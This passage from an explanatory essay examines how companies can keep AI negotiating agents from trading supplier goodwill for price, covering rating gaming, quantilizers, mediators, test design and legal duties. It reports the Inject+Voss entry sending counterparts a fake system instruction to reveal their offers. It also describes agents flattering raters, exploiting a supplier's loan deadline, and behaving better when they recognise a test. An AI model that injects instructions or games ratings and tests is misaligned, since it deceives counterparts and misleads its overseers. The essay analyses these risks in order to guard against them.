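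In the MIT competition for AI negotiators, Vaccaro and colleagues ranked agents on both the value they claimed and the ratings their counterparts gave them. Inject+Voss claimed the most value, but its poor ratings hurt its overall standing. Each negotiation was a one-off, however, so the results couldn't show how much value a good rating would bring in later deals.

### When the rating becomes the target

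Goodhart's law applies to the rating as much as to the price. Once a rating counts towards the score, tuning will favour anything that raises it, even if the relationship doesn't improve. An agent could learn to save a small concession for the last message before the survey, or to flatter the sales manager who fills it in.

The competition entry Therapist 2.0 shows how an agent can display warmth to get better terms. Its instructions, as MIT Sloan quotes them, included "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist," but also told it to use active listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

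An agent could follow those instructions in two different ways. Suppose a supplier mentions that she has a loan payment due on Friday. The agent could sympathise and offer to pay her early in exchange for a lower price, which would leave both sides better off. Or it could sympathise just as warmly, stall until Thursday and then cut its offer. She might give the same rating in both cases if she fills in the survey straight away. But she may later work out why the agent stalled, and the buyer will then lose her goodwill.

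Therapist 2.0 created value as well as claiming it, so it may have used what it learned mostly to create value. Its good ratings from other AI agents can't establish whether it did. A company could learn more by surveying suppliers a month after signing, or by asking some of them to rate the negotiation after reading the agent's instructions. A supplier who still feels well treated after reading the instructions has probably formed a more durable opinion.

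Ratings can also lose their meaning because the people who give them become more generous. *Reputation Inflation* (Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, 2022) found that average ratings rose over time in online marketplaces where trading partners rate each other, and that better performance didn't explain the whole increase. Raters don't want to harm the person they are rating, so they feel pressure to give an above-average score. Those scores raise the average, and the next rater has to go higher still to avoid doing harm, until a rating that once meant "fine" looks like a complaint.

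Suppose inflation raises A's rating from 5.6 to 6.7 and B's from 4.8 to 6.5. The gap shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2, although B's suppliers are as unhelpful as before. At the old weight of $3,750, the lower rating costs B only $750, so B wins by $1,250. The manufacturer would have to raise the weight to $15,000 to offset the change, and it would know to do so only if it kept comparing ratings with the help suppliers actually gave.

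Suppliers have little reason to protect the feelings of a software agent, so that source of inflation may be weaker here. But a small supplier that depends on one large customer may be afraid to criticise the customer's system. Private ratings should help. In one marketplace that Filippas and his colleagues studied, buyers were more candid in private feedback than in public, but the private scores also began to rise when the platform started showing other buyers the aggregates. An outside firm could collect suppliers' answers and give the company only averages for each agent. The company could then tune the agent without being able to tell which supplier had complained.

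### Limits on what the agent may do

A company can set limits on its agent instead of putting a price on goodwill. One option is a minimum share of the surplus for the counterpart. If the supplier must keep at least half of the $20,000 surplus, the agent can't push the price below $100,000, so it can't get B's extra $2,000.

The manufacturer can set this floor correctly only if it knows the supplier's walk-away point, which is $90,000. If it guesses $86,000, it will think the surplus is $24,000 and allow a price of $98,000, which is what B gets. If the supplier convinces the manufacturer that the walk-away point is $96,000, the floor rises to $103,000. A supplier that knows the rule therefore has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

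A floor on price alone would also leave the agent free to press on other terms. Paying 30 days later might save the manufacturer $500 and cost the supplier $1,500. An agent that can't go below $100,000 could instead ask for 60 more days to pay, which would cost the supplier $3,000, more than the price cut the floor prevented. The floor should therefore apply to the estimated value of the whole package. Even then, the floor would cost the company money with suppliers whose goodwill it doesn't need.

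A company can ban particular tactics without estimating the supplier's costs. Inject+Voss sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. According to MIT Sloan, it told them their answers "will not be visible to me". A filter can block messages disguised as instructions to the other side's software. It can also check any claim about a rival's quote against the company's records and block the message if there is no such quote.

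A filter is less useful against statements that are true but misleading. For example, a buyer who has only opened a competitor's website might say "We are looking at several options." Tuning would also favour whichever hard tactics the rules still allowed, so someone would have to keep reading transcripts and updating the rules.

### Stopping short of the highest score

A company can also tell its agent to accept the first offer that is good enough, say $100,000 or less. The talks end sooner, and a supplier that starts at $100,000 doesn't have to defend its price, but the buyer gives up any further discount it could have won. If suppliers learn the threshold, those that would have opened at $97,000 have a reason to ask for $100,000. The threshold also covers only the price, so an agent could still lie to bring an offer of $104,000 down to $100,000.

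*Quantilizers* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proposes a way of limiting optimisation that also affects how the system pursues its score. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, a set of options with a probability for each, such as the messages that experienced human buyers would send. It ranks these options by score, keeps the top fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* is 0.1), and picks one at random, weighted by its original probability.

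No option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that can't be negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The company can limit harmful actions without knowing what harm they do. If experienced buyers rarely do something that ruins a relationship, a quantilizer with *q* set to 0.1 will do it at most ten times as often as they do.

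In the earlier example of a flawed proxy, an agent sent a fair offer 49% of the time, a curt offer 49% of the time and a false claim about a rival 2% of the time. The false claim had the highest proxy score but the lowest true quality.

| How the agent picks a message | False claims | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
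| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

The quantilizer with a *q* of 0.5 does best because it removes nearly all the curt offers and only doubles the rate of false claims. Finding that value required knowing the true quality, which a company wouldn't know.

Quantilizers protect well against rare and extreme behaviour, but much less against a steady trade-off between surplus and goodwill. In the earlier example of 100 versions with a correlation of −0.3, picking the version with the highest surplus gains about 2.5 standard deviations of surplus, worth $1,000 each, and loses 0.75 standard deviations of goodwill. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth gains about 1.75 and loses 0.53, so the company gives up about $750 to save 0.22 standard deviations of goodwill. This is worthwhile only if one standard deviation of goodwill is worth more than about $3,300, and in that case the company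 would do better still to stop selecting for surplus.

The guarantee also weakens if the company repeats the process on its own results. If each month's selected versions become the next month's base distribution and *q* is 0.5, the limit doubles every month. After a year, a harmful habit could be up to 4,096 times as common as it was at the start, a limit too high to constrain most habits. The company can avoid this by starting each month from the same human base distribution.

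### When rivals don't hold back

Anthropic's book-swapping experiment gives one estimate of how much agents lose by showing restraint. Anthropic instructed half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, according to Clubic, a French technology site. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of the smaller Haiku model raised scores by 0.12. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish business article, also emphasised how small the gain from ruthlessness was.

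The scores relied on Claude's rankings of the books, so they may not match what the participants wanted. The participants were also colleagues swapping one book each, and a company that buys millions of dollars' worth of parts might lose much more by holding back. Still, if a company usually gives up this little by holding back, it doesn't need to value goodwill very highly to justify doing so.

The cost can matter more when companies compete. In the earlier example of two buyers that share suppliers, keeping Agent A costs the manufacturer $500 per supplier whatever its rival does, and the rival gets part of the benefit.

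Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* treats the choice of agents as a game played before negotiation starts. In its invented example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each picks either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards its user.

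| Designs | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Without intervention, the parties end up in the first row, because each always does better with a cheap model and the second always does better with the tool. If a platform bans the tool, they move to the second row. The total rises by 0.67, but the second party loses 0.05 and might oppose the ban. The first party gains 0.72, so it could pay the second 0.10 and both would gain. Both would also do better in the third row than in the first, but banning the tool won't move them there because each would still save money by switching to a cheap model.

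Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider mediators that change the payoffs. In some games, a mediator can promise a payment that makes the desired choice best for everyone, without ever having to pay it. Similarly, if both buyers face a fine of $600 per supplier for using B, each does better with A whatever the other does, and nobody pays the fine. The fine can be much smaller than the $3,000 of help that B destroys because it only has to outweigh the $500 each company gains by switching.

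A mediator that can only make recommendations would be less useful. Madmon and Tennenholtz show that recommendations can help two parties agree on a message format, where each mainly wants to match the other. But B is better for each buyer whatever the other does, so neither would follow advice to use A.

Someone would also have to verify which agent each buyer uses and collect the fine. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that bans suit platforms that control the agents' tools, but that elsewhere bans can hold back useful technology or encourage people to evade them. A marketplace might have that control, but two manufacturers that buy directly from suppliers have no such platform. If the manufacturers agreed on how hard to bargain, they might break competition law. Clubic reports that in July 2026 the French competition authority passed on companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with each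 other could end up colluding.

An objective that includes every party's payoff can still leave out goodwill. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly measure social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs. If those payoffs include nothing after signing, a mediator could raise the total and still leave suppliers less willing to help.

### Tests that can detect the loss

An ordinary A/B test assigns each supplier separately, and gossip between suppliers then raises prices in both groups. The manufacturer can reduce this problem by assigning a whole trade, such as all its makers of plastic parts, to one agent. If suppliers talk only within their trade, those facing A will charge $100,000 and those facing B will charge $99,000, and the test will measure the true saving of $1,000. If a fifth of what they hear comes from the whole pool of suppliers, the gap will be $1,200, which is still much closer to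 the true saving than the $2,000 measured in the ordinary test.

Group assignment needs more suppliers because those in the same trade tend to behave alike, so each extra one adds less information. The required number goes up by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of suppliers in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between two suppliers in the same group. With ten suppliers per trade and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

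| Chance of detecting B's effect on help within a year | Suppliers per agent, assigned separately | Suppliers per agent, assigned by trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 190 |
| 80% | 200 | 380 |

If shortages tend to affect a whole trade at once, *ρ* might be 0.5. The factor would then be 5.5, and each agent would need about 1,100 suppliers for an 80% chance of detection. Few companies buy similar parts from that many suppliers, but several customers of the same software vendor could pool their results.

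The manufacturer could also leave some trades with A for several years while it tunes B for the others. It could then measure the combined effect of many small changes, as Facebook did with its holdout group. If B did no harm, the manufacturer would have lost $600,000 in savings by keeping 100 suppliers with A for three years. The company would also have to keep A unchanged, which may be impossible if the developer retires the model it runs on.

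The results would take three years, and by then the company would have replaced the agents it tested. But the results would still show how much help the company loses when an agent bargains harder, and it could use that figure to set the weight on goodwill for later agents.

Companies can meanwhile score events that happen sooner than a shortage by recording whether suppliers renew, how much their quotes change, how often they dispute an invoice and which requests they refuse. They should also record which agent version negotiated each contract, or they won't be able to trace a dispute to that version a year later. They could make part of the AI vendor's fee payable only when a supplier renews, which would give the vendor a reason to care what happens after signing.

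Renewal rates can overstate goodwill when suppliers depend on one buyer. A firm that sells 60% of its output to one retailer will probably renew even if it resents the retailer, and may be too afraid to dispute an invoice. The same AI negotiator could lose a third of its suppliers in a trade where they have other customers.

### Leaving some negotiations to people

A company can reserve its most sensitive relationships for human buyers. Suppose a human buyer gets the same $100,000 price as Agent A, keeps the supplier willing to help, and costs $600 in working time per contract. Agent B saves $2,000 on the price but halves the supplier's help. If a shortage occurs in one year out of five, the human buyer is better than Agent B when a rush delivery is worth more than $26,000. The company should sort suppliers by how much a refusal would cost it, which can be very different from how much it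 spends with them.

But in this example, A would do as well as the human buyer and save the $600. Human buyers are worth their cost only if they protect goodwill better than the gentlest available agent. General Motors' experience in the 1990s shows that they can destroy it too. A buyer whose bonus depends on savings has much the same objective as an agent tuned on price.

An agent can also do better by asking the user about relationships before it starts negotiating. The market in Anthropic's book-swapping experiment fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users. In the company's earlier marketplace experiment, one employee used the interview to ask for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. People may say how they want an agent to talk without thinking to mention a colleague they don't want to offend.

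Specific questions would probably work better than an open invitation to give instructions. The agent could ask the manufacturer's buyer which suppliers she would call in an emergency, and how much more she would pay to keep each of them willing to help. Her answers would give the agent a rough weight for each supplier. She may be guessing if she has never had to ask for a rush delivery, but a guess is better than a weight of zero.

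The buyer can't foresee everything, so her agent also needs instructions on when to consult her. If it asks before every offer, she might as well negotiate herself. It could instead ask only when a supplier says something that suggests the relationship is at risk, for example that the terms would force layoffs.

### Duties towards the other side

Human representatives already work under rules on how they treat the other side. The American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person, but the comments to the rule say that statements about what settlement a client would accept usually don't count as such. Under similar rules, a purchasing agent couldn't invent a rival's quote, but it could falsely say that $98,000 was its limit. Agent B could follow these rules and still get its $98,000.

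The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this problem. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the company, which declined to comment. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays that Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes, and was examining what it calls "negotiating norms", such as how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents. The Insider, a Russian news site, adds that the company was studying how insistent an agent should be.

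Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney, and Clubic compares it to a mandate in French law, under which a representative can't exceed the powers granted. If suppliers can read the document, a promise in it not to lie could make them more willing to reveal what they need, which might help the two sides find more joint gains.

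A signed document could also make an agent tougher, because it would prove to the supplier that the agent must refuse anything less than, say, $12,000 of the surplus. The buyer could then win more of the surplus but lose the supplier's goodwill. The rules would therefore need to cover what users can put in the document as well as whether agents obey it.

Whether an agent should have duties to the other side depends partly on its role. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who moves between both. The paper argues for agents that act only in their users' interests, because a platform that controls the go-between can use it to extract value from both sides. Such an agent could still treat suppliers well if its user valued their goodwill. But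 if the user planned to sell the business next month, a duty to the user alone would give the agent no reason for restraint.

According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on the book-swapping experiment also raises the possibility of certifying AI agents. It notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need something similar, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. A duty to seek the best price would not build goodwill, and could discourage an agent from leaving the supplier a larger share. The test of understanding is more promising, provided it covers what the client wants from the relationship.

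A certifier could add a test of conduct. If an agent makes no false claims in 300 independent test negotiations, the certifier can be about 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than 1% of similar negotiations. Simulated negotiations cost little, so the certifier could repeat the test whenever the agent changes. An agent might behave better when it recognises a test, so the certifier would also need to check a sample of real transcripts.

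Rules about conduct would not remove other differences between agents. In the book-swapping experiment, the choice of model mattered six times as much as the instruction to be ruthless. According to Realtid, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that strong agents could help people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, but could widen inequality if mainly the wealthy have access to them. A supplier with a weak agent could therefore get poor terms every year, even from an honest buyer, and come to resent them.
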